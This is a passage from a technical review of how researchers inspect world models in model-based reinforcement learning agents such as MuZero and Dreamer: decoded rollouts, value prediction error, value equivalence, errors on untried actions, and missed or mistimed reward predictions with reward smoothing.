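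Cheung and He compare the three rows numerically. Their decoder outputs physical quantities such as positions and angles, and they subtract its error on encoded real frames from its error on predicted latent states. In the cube task, only 0.3% of the total error remained, so the decoded rollouts revealed almost nothing about the predictor. They also measured the distance between predicted and encoded latent states without a decoder. Across 15 saved versions of the block-pushing model, this distance had a correlation of 0.85 with the decoded error, but across individual steps within a model the correlation was 0.01. A trend over many rollouts is therefore better evidence than a single bad frame.

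### When a decoded picture misleads

A decoder can leave out information that the heads use. A typical decoder learns to reduce its average error over all pixels, and the ball in *Breakout* covers only a few of them. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a MuZero agent whose decoded *Breakout* frames had no ball, even when the decoder reconstructed the current screen without unrolling. The agent still averaged 359 points. It could hardly have done so without information about the ball, so the decoder probably failed to show it.

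An object missing from the decoded image can also be missing from the latent state. Burchi and Timofte replaced the plain backgrounds of 20 simulated control tasks with videos of driving cars. Dreamer's decoder then drew the background, which had no bearing on reward, and left out the robot's body. Dreamer's mean score was 84, against 740 with the plain backgrounds and 48 for random actions. In a task of catching a ball in a cup, it scored slightly below random. The low scores suggest that the latent state lacked information the heads needed. MuDreamer, which learns its latent state from rewards, values and actions, drew the body against a blurred background and scored 517.

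The decoded frames from *Breakout* and the driving videos have the same defect, and only the scores distinguished the two cases. Researchers also try a stronger decoder. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) compares three world models on robot scenes. For two of them, including LeWorldModel, the gripper and objects were still blurred after the decoder was doubled from 12 to 24 layers. The paper concludes only that these details are less accessible in the latent state, not that they are absent.

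*Mind the Gap* (2026) decodes both encoded and predicted latent states of a planning agent into recognisable scenes, and infers that lost visual information probably doesn't explain the agent's failures. But decoding only shows that the latent state contains the information. To find out whether a reward or value head uses it, researchers need probes and interventions on the latent state.

Some agents predict pixels directly. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) introduces one called DIAMOND, motivated by the concern that compressing frames into discrete latent states may lose visual details that matter for the task. Its world model generates the next frame, so the inspector sees the same imagined frames that the agent's policy receives, rather than a decoder's reconstruction of a hidden state. A separate network predicts the reward and the end of the episode.

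Better predictions also don't guarantee better decisions. Across those 15 versions of the block-pushing model, Cheung and He found no correlation between decoded one-step error and planning success (−0.01), although the error kept falling during training.

### A map of MuZero's latent states

An inspector can plot a small latent state directly. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on *MountainCar*, in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb out. The car's position and velocity fully describe its situation, but MuZero represented that situation with four numbers. They reduced these to three with *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, and coloured each point by the value head's output.

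Before training, all the points lay in nearly the same place. By the end they formed a curved sheet, with low values on one side and high values on the other. The grid of positions and velocities was still recognisable, although MuZero was not trained to reproduce either quantity. Training had also separated states that are neighbours in the original grid but have very different values. Such neighbours are common because a small difference in speed decides whether the car gets over the hill.

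De Vries and colleagues describe the map as grouping states that the car can reach from one another quickly. *MountainCar* is a poor test of whether MuZero groups states this way or by value, because the game has one starting region and one goal, so states that are close in time also have similar values. The shape of the sheet is also partly due to MuZero rescaling each latent state so that its smallest number is 0 and its largest is 1, which fixes two of the four numbers.

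De Vries and colleagues traced one successful drive through MuZero's latent space in two ways. For the first trace, they encoded every real observation. For the second, they encoded only the starting state and let the model unroll the same actions. The traces should have coincided, but in repeated experiments the unrolled one ran through a completely different region. MuZero's loss does not require an unrolled state to match the encoding of the real observation.

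The reward and value heads train on both encoded and unrolled states, so they can be accurate on an unrolled state that lies far from the corresponding encoded one. A decoder fitted afterwards only to encoded states may produce meaningless output for that same unrolled state. Training the added decoder on both kinds of state is safer.

To test how far the unrolled states stay useful, de Vries and colleagues let the agents see the real state only at set intervals. All the agents still solved *MountainCar* with one observation every ten steps, although training had unrolled the model only three steps. With longer gaps, most of them got worse. One version, with an extra loss that pulled unrolled states towards encoded ones, still succeeded with 200 steps between observations, the full length of an episode, though this result comes from a single run. The extra loss also sped up learning in *MountainCar*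 but did not help in *CartPole*, a pole-balancing task.

The method doesn't extend far beyond small problems. De Vries and colleagues note that reducing the latent state of an Atari game to three dimensions would make no sense.

### MuZero with a decoder in five games

Guei and colleagues made the most detailed study of what MuZero's model predicts. They trained agents on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row on a 15×15 board) and the Atari games *Breakout*, *Ms. Pacman* and *Pong*. They trained a decoder alongside each agent on states up to five unroll steps ahead. In the Atari games, they weighted the decoder's loss 25 times as heavily as in the board games and added a loss that aligns unrolled states with encoded ones. They compared each agent with one trained the same way but without the decoder loss.

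| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 1,089 Elo | 1,000 Elo |
| Gomoku | 1,049 Elo | 1,000 Elo |
| *Breakout* | 358.9 | 383.2 |
| *Ms. Pacman* | 4,528.7 | 3,732.8 |
| *Pong* | 19.65 | 20.07 |

The Elo ratings come from 200 games against the agent without a decoder, and correspond to scores of 125 and 114 out of 200. Guei and colleagues conclude that the decoder has no significant effect on play overall. The 21% gain in *Ms. Pacman* isn't small, but each row compares only two trained agents. When Guei and colleagues varied the weights of the two added losses in Go, the ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend, so differences of this size may come from chance in training. The decoder and the alignment loss may still make the model more accurate, so the errors below may be lower than an ordinary MuZero's.

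The decoded pictures were best in the board games and in familiar positions. For positions from late in training, the stones were accurate and most Atari objects had the right outlines. The finished agent no longer reaches positions from the start of training, when it still played badly, so these serve as a test on unfamiliar states. For these positions, the decoder drew blurry stones where there were none and left out bricks, ghosts and the ball in *Pong*.

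The decoded images became blurrier as the model unrolled further. In Go and Gomoku, the boards stayed clear for a few steps but were blurred after 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects and the score blurred sooner. Guei and colleagues also projected the decoded frames from whole games onto their principal components. In the board games, even rollouts from the opening position to the end followed the real game's path in this projection. In the Atari games, only the five-step rollouts did, which matches the number of steps used in training.

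Guei and colleagues then measured the errors in observations, latent states, policies, values and rewards over 500 games from the beginning of training and 500 from late in training. The errors generally grew with the number of unroll steps and were larger for the early games. In *Breakout* and *Ms. Pacman* they levelled off after about 100 steps. In Go and Gomoku they zigzagged, because the model predicted the first player's moves better than the second player's. In *Pong* the value and reward errors had regular spikes, which the researchers attribute to the model placing rewards at the wrong step.

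The value error in these plots is the squared difference between the value head's output on the unrolled state and its output on the encoded real state. It measures only how much unrolling changes the value, so a head that gives the same wrong value for both states would have an error of zero. The reward error, by contrast, compares the predicted reward with the reward the game actually gave.

### Impossible positions in a search tree

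Guei and colleagues also decoded a whole MuZero search tree in Gomoku, showing the true board, the decoded board, the policy and the value at each position. MuZero has access to the legal moves only at the root of its tree, so the search reached positions that can't occur. In one, a player put a stone on an occupied point. In others, play went on after Black had completed five in a row. The decoded boards were accurate for legal positions but blurry for impossible ones.

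The values were more reliable than the pictures. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had won, and the value still favoured Black. Guei and colleagues also unrolled 500 games from the opening to 100 steps past the end and compared the value with the real result. The value stayed accurate for about 10 steps past the end. This is partly because MuZero is trained to keep the value constant after a game ends. But training unrolls only five steps at a time, so the network must have generalised to the later steps.

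These states are common enough to matter, and they make up more of the tree as the game nears its end and as the search gets larger, because fewer legal moves remain to explore. A blurred board is a sign that the model has reached a state unlike those it was trained on, but it doesn't show that the model's value estimate there is wrong.

### Does averaging cancel the errors?

MuZero plays well even though its unrolled states are inaccurate. Guei and colleagues attribute this to its search, which ranks a move by averaging the value estimates of all the positions it has explored beyond that move, so an estimate that is too high can offset one that is too low.

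To test this, they averaged the values of N successive unrolled states and compared the result with the same average over encoded states. They used N = 1, 15 and 30 to imitate search trees of increasing depth. In Go, the errors were much smaller when N was greater than 1. In Gomoku, the errors also fell, levelling off around 0.2. In *Pong*, changing N made no significant difference.

They then argue from a classic result that this kind of tree search, with enough simulations, almost surely picks the best action, provided the average outcome for each action approaches that action's true value. If every value is the true one plus an error, the result still holds as long as the average error shrinks to zero.

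That condition is demanding. Suppose each value has a shared bias b, the same every time, and a random error with standard deviation σ that is independent from one state to the next. The mean squared error of an average of N values is then

b² + σ²/N

With no bias and σ = 0.3, averaging 15 values reduces the mean squared error from 0.09 to 0.006. With a bias of 0.3 and no random part, it stays at 0.09 however many values the search averages. Real errors are also unlikely to be independent, because mistakes in one unrolled state carry over to the next, so averaging reduces the error more slowly.

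The Go result looks like the unbiased case and the *Pong* result like the biased one. Guei and colleagues themselves describe the *Pong* values as stably too high or too low within a limited range. Their argument assumes that the average error falls as the search adds values, but it didn't in *Pong*, so the agent's near-perfect play there needs another explanation. The game may simply be easy, since the score was the same whatever the number of simulations.

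A bias can also be harmless if it affects every action equally. In the two-step corridor example, adding 0.3 to the scores of both rollouts leaves the robot walking right, while adding it only to the leftward one sends the robot into the wall. Guei and colleagues measured errors along the moves the agent actually played, one continuation per position, so we can't tell from their data whether the bias differs between actions. A search also returns more often to positions with high values, including mistakenly high ones, rather than averaging over positions at random.

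Guei and colleagues' last experiment varied the number of simulations per move, taking performance at 400 as 100%. Performance improved with more search in Go and Gomoku and stayed level in *Pong*, but it fell in *Breakout* and *Ms. Pacman* once the search reached thousands of simulations. They suggest that accumulated value errors caused the drop. That is plausible, but they had left these two games out of the averaging test because the models for them were less accurate, so nobody knows whether the errors there have a shared bias. The Atari agents had also trained with only 18 simulations per move, and a search a hundred times larger reaches depths that the model was never trained on.

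One version of the display could show whether more search would help. An inspector would restore the game to one position, play out each candidate action for real, and plot each action's signed value error. If the errors scatter around zero, more search should help. If the predicted values are too high for only some actions, more search will wrongly favour those actions.

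## Checking value predictions for the agent's own policy and for others

A plot of one imagined rollout shows where one prediction went wrong. To judge how far to trust a model's value predictions in general, an inspector has to measure their error over many states. The inspector also has to say which policy the measurement applies to, because a model can be accurate about the actions an agent normally takes and badly wrong about the alternatives.

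### Value prediction error

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, define the error first for a fixed sequence of h actions. They run the actions in the environment from some state and record the real rewards r. They then unroll the model from the same state with the same actions and record the predicted rewards r̂. The *value prediction error* is the gap between the two discounted sums:

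error = | (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹r_h₋₁) − (r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹r̂_h₋₁) |

Suppose the discount is 0.9, the real rewards are 1, 0 and 1, and the model predicts 1, 0.2 and 0.5.

| Step | Weight | Real reward | Predicted reward | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | +0.18 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.405 |
| Return | | 1.81 | 1.585 | −0.225 |

The value prediction error is 0.225, but the absolute values of the weighted differences add up to 0.585. The error is smaller because the false reward at step 2 offsets part of the missing reward at step 3. If the model had predicted 0.45 at step 2, both returns would be 1.81 and the error would be zero, even though two of the three rewards would still be wrong.

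The cancellation does no harm when the planner compares this sequence as a whole, but the planner also evaluates sequences that share only the first two actions. Those sequences include the false reward without the shortfall that offsets it, so the planner overestimates their value. For this reason, the sum of absolute reward errors is worth recording alongside the value prediction error.

To compute a policy's error, He and colleagues average the signed difference over all the action sequences the policy might produce, then take the absolute value. This allows a second kind of cancellation, between errors on different sequences. If a policy chooses equally often between two sequences, and the model overestimates the value of one by 0.3 and underestimates the other by 0.3, the policy's error is zero. But a planner choosing between them would use a value difference that is wrong by 0.6.

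This definition uses only the reward head and the world model. An inspector can include the value head by adding its discounted output at the last imagined state and letting the real episode continue under the agent's usual policy. Both versions compare predictions with rewards from the environment, whereas the value error that Guei and colleagues plotted compares two outputs of the same head.

### What value equivalence requires

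MuZero's designers didn't intend its model to copy the environment. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out what such a model has to preserve instead. Their definition rests on the *Bellman update*, which looks one step ahead under a policy π:

(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γv(s′)]

Here v is any function that gives each state a number, and s′ is the next state. A model is *value equivalent* to the environment for a set of policies and a set of functions if it gives the same result as the environment for every pair of one policy and one function from those sets. It may be wrong about anything else. Fewer models qualify as the sets grow, and only a perfect model qualifies when the sets include all policies and all functions.

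*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) simplifies the requirement so that one only has to choose a set of policies. A model is properly value equivalent if it gives every policy in the set its true value in every state. If the set contains all deterministic policies, the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment. Leaving out a single policy breaks this guarantee, because that policy may be the only optimal one and the model could undervalue it.

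An omitted policy can also get too high a value. Suppose the corridor robot's model is correct except that it predicts a step left from cell 1 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The values for "always right" don't involve that step, so they are exact, and the model is properly value equivalent for this policy. But a planner that starts in cell 2 computes a return of 0.90 for two steps left and only 0.81 for three steps right, so it sends the robot to the wall. Checking the policy "always left" would expose the error, since the model gives it a value of 1 in cell 1 and the true value is 0.

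MuZero's training resembles the case with one policy. Grimm and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of its loss, that reducing the loss also reduces the value error for the policy that collects the data, but the proof doesn't cover other policies. To address this, they stored earlier versions of the policy with their value functions and added a loss term for these pairs. This improved the median score across 57 Atari games by a small but significant amount. Replaying old recordings, as many versions of MuZero do, may have some of the same effect.

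A model can have correct values even if its imagined rollouts contain impossible steps. Grimm and colleagues trained models to match the values of all policies in a grid of four connected rooms. One of these models contained many diagonal moves that are impossible in the real grid, but its values were still correct, so the false moves had to "balance out".

### How far a policy can stray

The corridor model's mistake would hardly show up in training, and the same can happen on a larger scale. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes an agent that almost never takes a certain action, which leads to a region where all rewards are negative. So little data comes from this region that the model can predict a reward of 20 there with almost no effect on its average loss, and the best policy in the model then takes the rare action every time.

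Delgrange and colleagues also prove that this can't happen if the new policy stays close enough to the old one. Their theorem applies to models trained with particular reward and transition losses, and it assumes that nearby latent states behave similarly. It bounds the gap between the return in the model and the return in the environment, provided that the new policy multiplies each action's probability by less than 1/γ. With a discount of 0.9, an action that the old policy took 10% of the time can rise to just over 11%. With the 0.997 that Dreamer and Atari MuZero use, it can rise to 10.03%. A model may well be accurate far beyond this limit, but showing this requires evidence from the environment.

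Recordings of the agent's normal behaviour can't supply that evidence. A robot that always steps right produces the same recordings whether a step left from cell 1 leads to a wall or to a second coin. In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove this as a theorem about failures. They construct a family of environments in which an agent with a given world model and planner behaves identically, however many episodes it plays. In one, the world model causes all of the lost return, and in another the planner does. The world model can be exact in every situation the agent meets, and the environments can differ only in the results of actions it doesn't try.

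### MuZero's errors on its own and other behaviour

He and colleagues measured how large these errors are. They trained 30 MuZero agents on *Cart Pole*, 30 on *Lunar Lander* and 20 on *Breakout*, saving each network at several stages of training. All three environments were deterministic, so randomness in the environment can't explain a wrong prediction.

The first and easiest test was to predict the return MuZero earns when it chooses moves by search. The errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily as the horizon approached the number of unroll steps used in training (ten in *Cart Pole* and *Lunar Lander*, five in *Breakout*). So the models weren't fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected their data.

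Next, He and colleagues tried every possible action sequence from each sampled state, using sequences of eight actions in *Cart Pole* and four in the other two games. *Cart Pole* offers two choices at each step, so each state had 256 sequences. They ranked the sequences by how likely MuZero was to carry them out and averaged the errors at each rank. Less likely sequences had larger average errors in all three games and throughout training. The trend seemed to grow clearer later in training, possibly because the policy becomes more deterministic as it improves.

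Many unlikely sequences are bad play, and errors on some of them may do the agent no harm. He and colleagues therefore also tested sensible policies, taken from the same agent at other stages of training. They used the model from one stage to evaluate the policy from another. Every model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In *Cart Pole* and *Lunar Lander*, early models had large errors on the later and better policies. The pattern was weaker in *Breakout*, where five steps may be too few for the policies to produce different rewards. When the researchers extended the horizon to 50 steps, the errors became much larger and the mismatch between stages became more obvious.

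He et al. infer that if a model doesn't assign a high value to good play, searching deeper with that model won't find it. This inference depends on the sign of the value errors, but they measured only absolute errors. If the early models valued later policies too low, search would miss good play, whereas values that were too high would at least lead the agent to try it and collect corrective data. An inspector repeating the test should record the sign of each error.

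### The policy prior as protection

These errors would matter less if the search never encountered them. To check whether it does, He and colleagues ran MuZero's tree search in the learned model and in the true environment, each with and without the policy prior. Without the prior, all actions started with equal probability. They replaced the value head with random rollouts at the leaves of the tree so that the comparison would depend on the world model.

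| Search in the learned model | *Cart Pole* | *Lunar Lander* | *Breakout* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the policy prior | some success, far below the true model | complete failure | complete failure |
| With the policy prior | better than the prior alone | better than the prior alone | no better than the prior alone |

In *Cart Pole* and *Lunar Lander*, even with the prior, search in the learned model improved the agent much less than search in the true environment did, because of the model's errors.

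The test is harsh. It uses random actions, on which the model is weakest, and its rollouts ran for up to 128 steps in *Lunar Lander* and 32 in *Breakout*, compared with ten and five unroll steps in training. A normal MuZero search stops at the edge of the tree and uses the value head's estimate there. The complete failures therefore reflect both unfamiliar actions and very long unrolls, and they probably overstate how badly an ordinary search would do without the prior.

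He and colleagues measured how the policy prior affects value prediction error in *Cart Pole*. After 2,000 training steps, they recorded the error along the paths that the search had simulated. Searches guided by the prior had lower errors than searches without it and stayed closer to the actions the prior favoured. Training moves the prior towards MuZero's own behaviour, where the model is most accurate, so the prior steers the search away from the worst errors.

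The wrong values remain in the network, though, and can affect behaviour if someone changes the planner or the prior. An inspector who reads the heads for every available action will also see them.

DeepMind researchers had earlier found the same problem in the value head. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, they replaced the tree search in trained MuZero agents with breadth-first search, which expands every action regardless of the prior. Performance collapsed, even when they also replaced the world model with the real simulator, leaving the value head as the only learned part in use. In the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*, which has five actions, a search of five steps tries each action once and picks the one with the highest value. This did substantially worse than following the policy prior without search. The researchers concluded that the value head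 is probably least accurate for actions with a low probability.

Both the world model and the value head are unreliable for behaviour the agent rarely shows. He et al. found errors in the world model when they tested it without the value head, and the DeepMind team found errors in the value head when they tested it without the world model.

### New levels and new tasks

Unfamiliar environments also test this weakness, because the agent meets states that its policy never reached in training. The DeepMind team trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a small *Pac-Man* game and then gave them new mazes. Search in the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but scores fell sharply beyond that. With the real simulator, the agents did somewhat better but levelled off far below the score that direct training on those mazes would have given, because even a perfect model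 couldn't make up for a value head and policy prior that didn't generalise.

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, asked whether extra training signals would help. They trained MuZero on 500 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, whose levels a program generates, and tested it on levels it had not seen. They compared ordinary MuZero with versions that had one additional loss:

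| Agent | Mean normalised score on new levels |
|---|---|
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| with image reconstruction | 0.57 |
| with a contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| with a self-predictive loss | 0.64 |

A *contrastive loss* trains the model to tell the true future frame from unrelated ones. A *self-predictive loss*, or consistency loss, aligns unrolled latent states with encoded ones, as in the MountainCar experiments. The gains depended on varied data, and the extra losses hardly helped when there were only ten training levels.

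Decoded frames suggest that the improvement came from latent states that retained more information as the model unrolled. In the game *Chaser*, ordinary MuZero's latent state contained the character's precise position at the current moment but not after five unroll steps, while the version with reconstruction kept it. Anand and colleagues suggest that in varied environments, reward and value alone may be too weak a signal for the model to learn even the dynamics that matter to the task.

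The benefit of reconstruction disappeared when the reward changed. After training on 45 tasks from Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, MuZero succeeded in 17.7% of attempts at new tasks without further practice, and the version with reconstruction succeeded in 18.5%. After training on ten tasks, they succeeded in 26.5% and 25.0% of attempts. One explanation in the paper is that a model trained on some tasks' rewards over-represents the features that those tasks need. Its data also come from behaviour suited to the old tasks, so they may not cover the policies that new tasks need.

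### Do reconstruction and consistency losses fix the values?

Jinke He and colleagues studied MuZero without reconstruction or consistency losses. They suggest that these losses might help a model generalise when data are scarce, but leave the question for later work. The evidence since then is only indirect.

The DeepMind team's reconstruction loss made MuZero's model only slightly more accurate. In 2025, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues found in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that a consistency loss was necessary for any real success on simulated humanoid tasks, which are among the hardest in a standard benchmark. The consistency loss gives the model something to learn before the value head is accurate.

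The same paper identifies an error that wider data can't remove. It arises when an agent combines MuZero's loss with a model that samples its next latent state, even if the model is perfect. Suppose a coin is present half of the time, and the model imagines a coin half of the time, as it should. The imagined and real outcomes are independent, so an imagined state gets a real return of 1 in half of the cases and 0 in the other half, whether or not it contains a coin. The value head therefore learns 0.5 for both imagined states, although the true values are 1 with a coin and 0 without. Voelcker and colleagues correct part of the error by subtracting an estimate of the variance from the model's loss, and they recommend training the value head separately on ordinary targets. MuZero's model doesn't sample, so it doesn't have this error.

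A consistency loss can introduce its own error in a random environment. If the model gives a single prediction, the loss pulls that prediction towards the average of the possible next latent states. But if the value head outputs 1 for one latent state and 0 for another, it may not output 0.5 halfway between them.

Newer variants of Dreamer replace reconstruction with predictions in latent space. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) matches the standard agent on *Crafter*, a small survival game. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) reports better results on tasks that need memory and navigation, and results equal to strong baselines on simulated control. These results are task scores, which can rise because the agent's policy improved, without any change in how well the model evaluates other policies.

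A direct test would repeat He and colleagues' comparison across training stages, once for each loss. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) uses a design that would suit this test. It trains world models without task rewards, using Dreamer's reconstruction loss and two decoder-free alternatives, and separate reward heads learn each task without altering the world model. Any difference in value errors would then come from the loss, not from a latent state shaped by one task.

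### Testing an action the agent didn't take

The surest way to check an untried action is to take it from a saved state and then let the agent continue with its usual policy. This tests a single departure from that policy, which is what the value head's prediction after an unusual action is supposed to reflect. Testing a different policy requires following it at every step.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a check in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, using a language-model agent in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The agent's critic estimates how likely the agent is to complete the task. From randomly chosen states, the researchers carried out each action the policy had proposed and played three continuations of each. They then looked at 195 pairs of actions with different success rates.

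The critic ranked 57% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 53% on the half of the pairs where its two values were closest, and 71% on the quarter where they were furthest apart. Each action had only three continuations, so in some pairs the better result was due to chance, and the critic's true accuracy may be rather higher than 57%. In 12 pairs, one action succeeded in all three continuations and the other in none, and the critic ranked 11 of these correctly.

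Even this weak ranking helped the agent choose better actions. When the agent chose among four proposed actions by the critic's value for the real next state, it succeeded 70.4% of the time, compared with 56.9% for a majority vote. When a world model predicted the next states instead, the success rate was 66.4%. The world model's predictions were exact for 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed new objects.

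Both results come from favourable conditions. The policy itself had proposed all the actions, so none was truly foreign to it. For this test, Gao and colleagues had also trained the world model on the outcomes of actions the agent considered but didn't choose. These outcomes made up 44% of the model's data, and an ordinary agent doesn't have them.

When comparing two actions, the size of the gap between their values matters as much as the accuracy of those values. Zhu and colleagues prove that a tiny error in a model's transitions can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied actions. They also prove that a model can be wrong about every transition and still have exact values. Their rule is to accept a predicted advantage only if it exceeds the sum of both options' possible errors. They tested this rule on language-model agents that call software tools. With one small model, the average success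 rate was 51% when the agent always followed the world model, 63% when it ignored the world model, and 92% when it followed the world model only if the predicted advantage passed the check.

In the faulty corridor model, the predicted advantage of going left from cell 2 is 0.90 − 0.81 = 0.09. Even if an inspector measured the value of going right a thousand times and found no error, those measurements would not reveal the error in the value of going left. The predicted value of an action that the agent never takes is weak evidence about that action, because it mostly reflects how the network extends what it learned elsewhere. If the inspector has no way to try the action, they should report the value as untested, unless the agent's own uncertainty signals give some reason to rely on it or reject it.

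## Finding rewards that the head misses or misplaces

Value prediction error combines the rewards along a whole sequence, so it doesn't show which reward the head got wrong. The head may have missed a reward, predicted it at the wrong step, or predicted one that never occurred. These mistakes affect the agent differently, and the usual training losses don't reliably show which is worst.

### Why a rare reward is hard to predict

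Suppose a recording contains a single reward of 1, at step 10, and the head learns by minimizing squared error. If it predicts the reward at step 9, it makes an error of 1 at step 9, where there was no reward, and another error of 1 at step 10, where it predicted 0, for a total of 2. A head that outputs 0 throughout makes only the second error, for a total of 1. Squared error therefore penalizes predicting the reward one step early twice as much as missing it entirely.

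*DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) uses this comparison to explain why reward heads miss rare rewards entirely. But a head can also spread its predicted reward over several steps. Suppose the reward is equally likely to fall on any of five steps, and the latent states don't indicate which. The table compares three predictions under three losses. For cross-entropy, the reward is either 0 or 1, and "certain" means a predicted probability of 99%.

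| Prediction | Squared error | Absolute error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of no reward at any step | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.65 |
| Certain of the reward at one chosen step | 1.60 | 1.60 | 7.40 |
| A 20% chance at each step | 0.80 | 1.60 | 2.50 |

Under squared error, the best output is 0.2 at each of the five steps, which adds up to the correct total of 1. Predicting zero at every step is best only under absolute error. Spreading the prediction doesn't reduce the expected squared error much, though. It lowers it from 1 to 0.80 here, and only to 0.95 if the reward could fall on any of 20 steps, so training pushes the head only weakly toward this solution.

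Dreamer's categorical loss gives a stronger incentive to hedge. A confident prediction at the wrong step still incurs about twice the loss of a confident prediction of no reward, but hedging now cuts the loss almost in half. The loss also has no upper limit when the head rules out a reward that then arrives. A well-trained categorical head should therefore put some probability on the reward at every step where it might come.

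Lee and colleagues' own experiments used this categorical loss, so the squared-error argument can't fully explain what they found.

### The rewards Dreamer missed

Lee and colleagues compared the third-generation Dreamer's predicted rewards with the real ones in four environments:

- **RoboDesk:** a robot arm pushes a block into a bin, pushes another off the table and presses a button, in that order. Each completed task earns 300, on top of small rewards for progress.
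- **Hand:** a robotic hand turns a block to a series of orientations, also for 300 each.
- **Earthmoving:** a wheel loader picks up rocks and drops them into a truck.
- **Crafter:** the player earns 1 for the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements, such as collecting water.

In all four, the head missed many of the large, rare rewards. Some are hard even for a person to time, as in RoboDesk, where the reward comes when the block first touches the bin but the camera doesn't show the moment of contact. The difficulty in Crafter is instead that each achievement is rewarded only once, so the same action can earn 1 the first time and 0 the second.

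The agents struggled at the steps where the head missed rewards. In RoboDesk, the head didn't reliably detect completion of the second task, and the agent learned the first task but never got past it. In Earthmoving, the head missed the rewards for successful dumping, and the loader often dropped its rocks beside the truck.

Part of the problem may be the logarithmic averaging in Dreamer's first preprint, which turns a 20% chance of a reward of 300 into a prediction of 2.1 instead of 60. A head that correctly spread the reward's probability over five steps would then seem to have missed the reward, and the critic would have almost no reward to learn from. This can't explain the misses in Crafter, where a 20% chance of a reward of 1 becomes 0.15 instead of 0.20.

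A missed reward should do less damage in the *Nature* version of Dreamer, whose critic also learns from recorded rewards.

### Smoothing the rewards

Lee and colleagues' remedy is to spread each reward over neighbouring steps before storing the episode. Leaving out the discount, the smoothed reward is

r̃ₜ = Σᵢ fᵢ rₜ₊ᵢ, where the weights fᵢ add up to 1

The head and the rest of the agent then learn only from smoothed rewards. *Uniform* smoothing over nine steps turns a reward of 1 into nine rewards of 0.11. Predicting this block one step early now gives a squared error of 0.025, while predicting nothing gives 0.11, so a slightly mistimed prediction has become better than none. *Gaussian* smoothing uses a bell-shaped curve, and *exponential* smoothing spreads the reward only over later steps.

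Gaussian and uniform smoothing clearly improved the agents in RoboDesk, Hand and Earthmoving. All three kinds of smoothing made little difference on Atari games and standard control tasks, where rewards are easier to predict. Smoothing also let TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, complete Hand tasks it otherwise couldn't solve consistently. Since the agents differed only in their rewards, this is good evidence that reward prediction had limited their performance.

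Lee and colleagues tested other explanations in RoboDesk. To see whether the head had too few examples, they drew half of the training sequences from those containing a rare reward. This *oversampling* helped, but the agent still learned more slowly than with smoothing. Enlarging the head from four layers of 768 units to six layers of 1,280 made almost no difference. Rewards were also hard to predict with squared or absolute error. Absolute error made the agent much worse, as expected, because it favours predicting zero reward.

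### Better detection, worse play

In Crafter, smoothing made the head better at detecting rewards for 15 of the 19 achievements that the agents reached. But with Gaussian or uniform smoothing, the agent played worse than ordinary Dreamer.

The detection result is weaker than it looks because the threshold was much lower for smoothed rewards. Lee and colleagues counted a reward as detected if the head's output at that exact step was more than half of its training target. For ordinary Dreamer, the output had to exceed 0.5. Gaussian smoothing with their settings lowers a lone reward of 1 to a peak of about 0.13, so a head trained on smoothed rewards needed only about 0.07. A head that correctly predicted 0.2 at each of five possible steps would miss the reward by the first threshold and detect it by the second. The comparison also didn't count false alarms.

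Lee and colleagues suspect that false alarms caused the worse play. Gaussian and uniform smoothing move part of each reward to the steps before it, so the head has to predict whether the agent is about to succeed. They tested this with two one-sided versions of uniform smoothing. The agent played best when smoothing moved rewards only to later steps, worse when it moved them in both directions, and worst when it moved them only to earlier steps. In plots of five episodes, the heads that had to anticipate rewards produced more false alarms, while the head trained without smoothing produced few but missed many rewards.

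The ordering supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they didn't change the number of false alarms directly. Also, some apparent false alarms are correct. A head trained to anticipate a reward should give a positive output just before one, so that output is false only if no reward follows.

If the head misses an achievement, the agent loses one reason to pursue it, while a false reward gives the agent something new to pursue. A small timing error usually matters less than either. With Dreamer's discount of 0.997, predicting a reward three steps late lowers its contribution to the return by less than 1%.

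### When images outweigh the reward

A head can also miss rewards because the latent state lacks the information it needs. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023) traces this problem to how Dreamer adds up its training losses. The image loss covers all 12,288 colour values in a 64×64 image, while the reward loss covers one number. In DreamerV2, the reward loss was about a hundred times smaller than the image loss, so training mostly improved the images.

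Ma and colleagues multiplied the reward loss by 10 or 100 in three simulated robot-arm tasks, and the agents learned much faster. They then trained world models with different reward-loss weights on the same recordings of a lever-pulling task. In one recording, the arm moved but failed to lift the lever. The model with the ordinary weight had wrongly learned that the lever moves with the arm, and it predicted the wrong rewards. The model with 100 times that weight made neither mistake. A decoded picture that agrees with a predicted reward is therefore weak evidence that the reward is correct, since the same error in the latent state can affect both.

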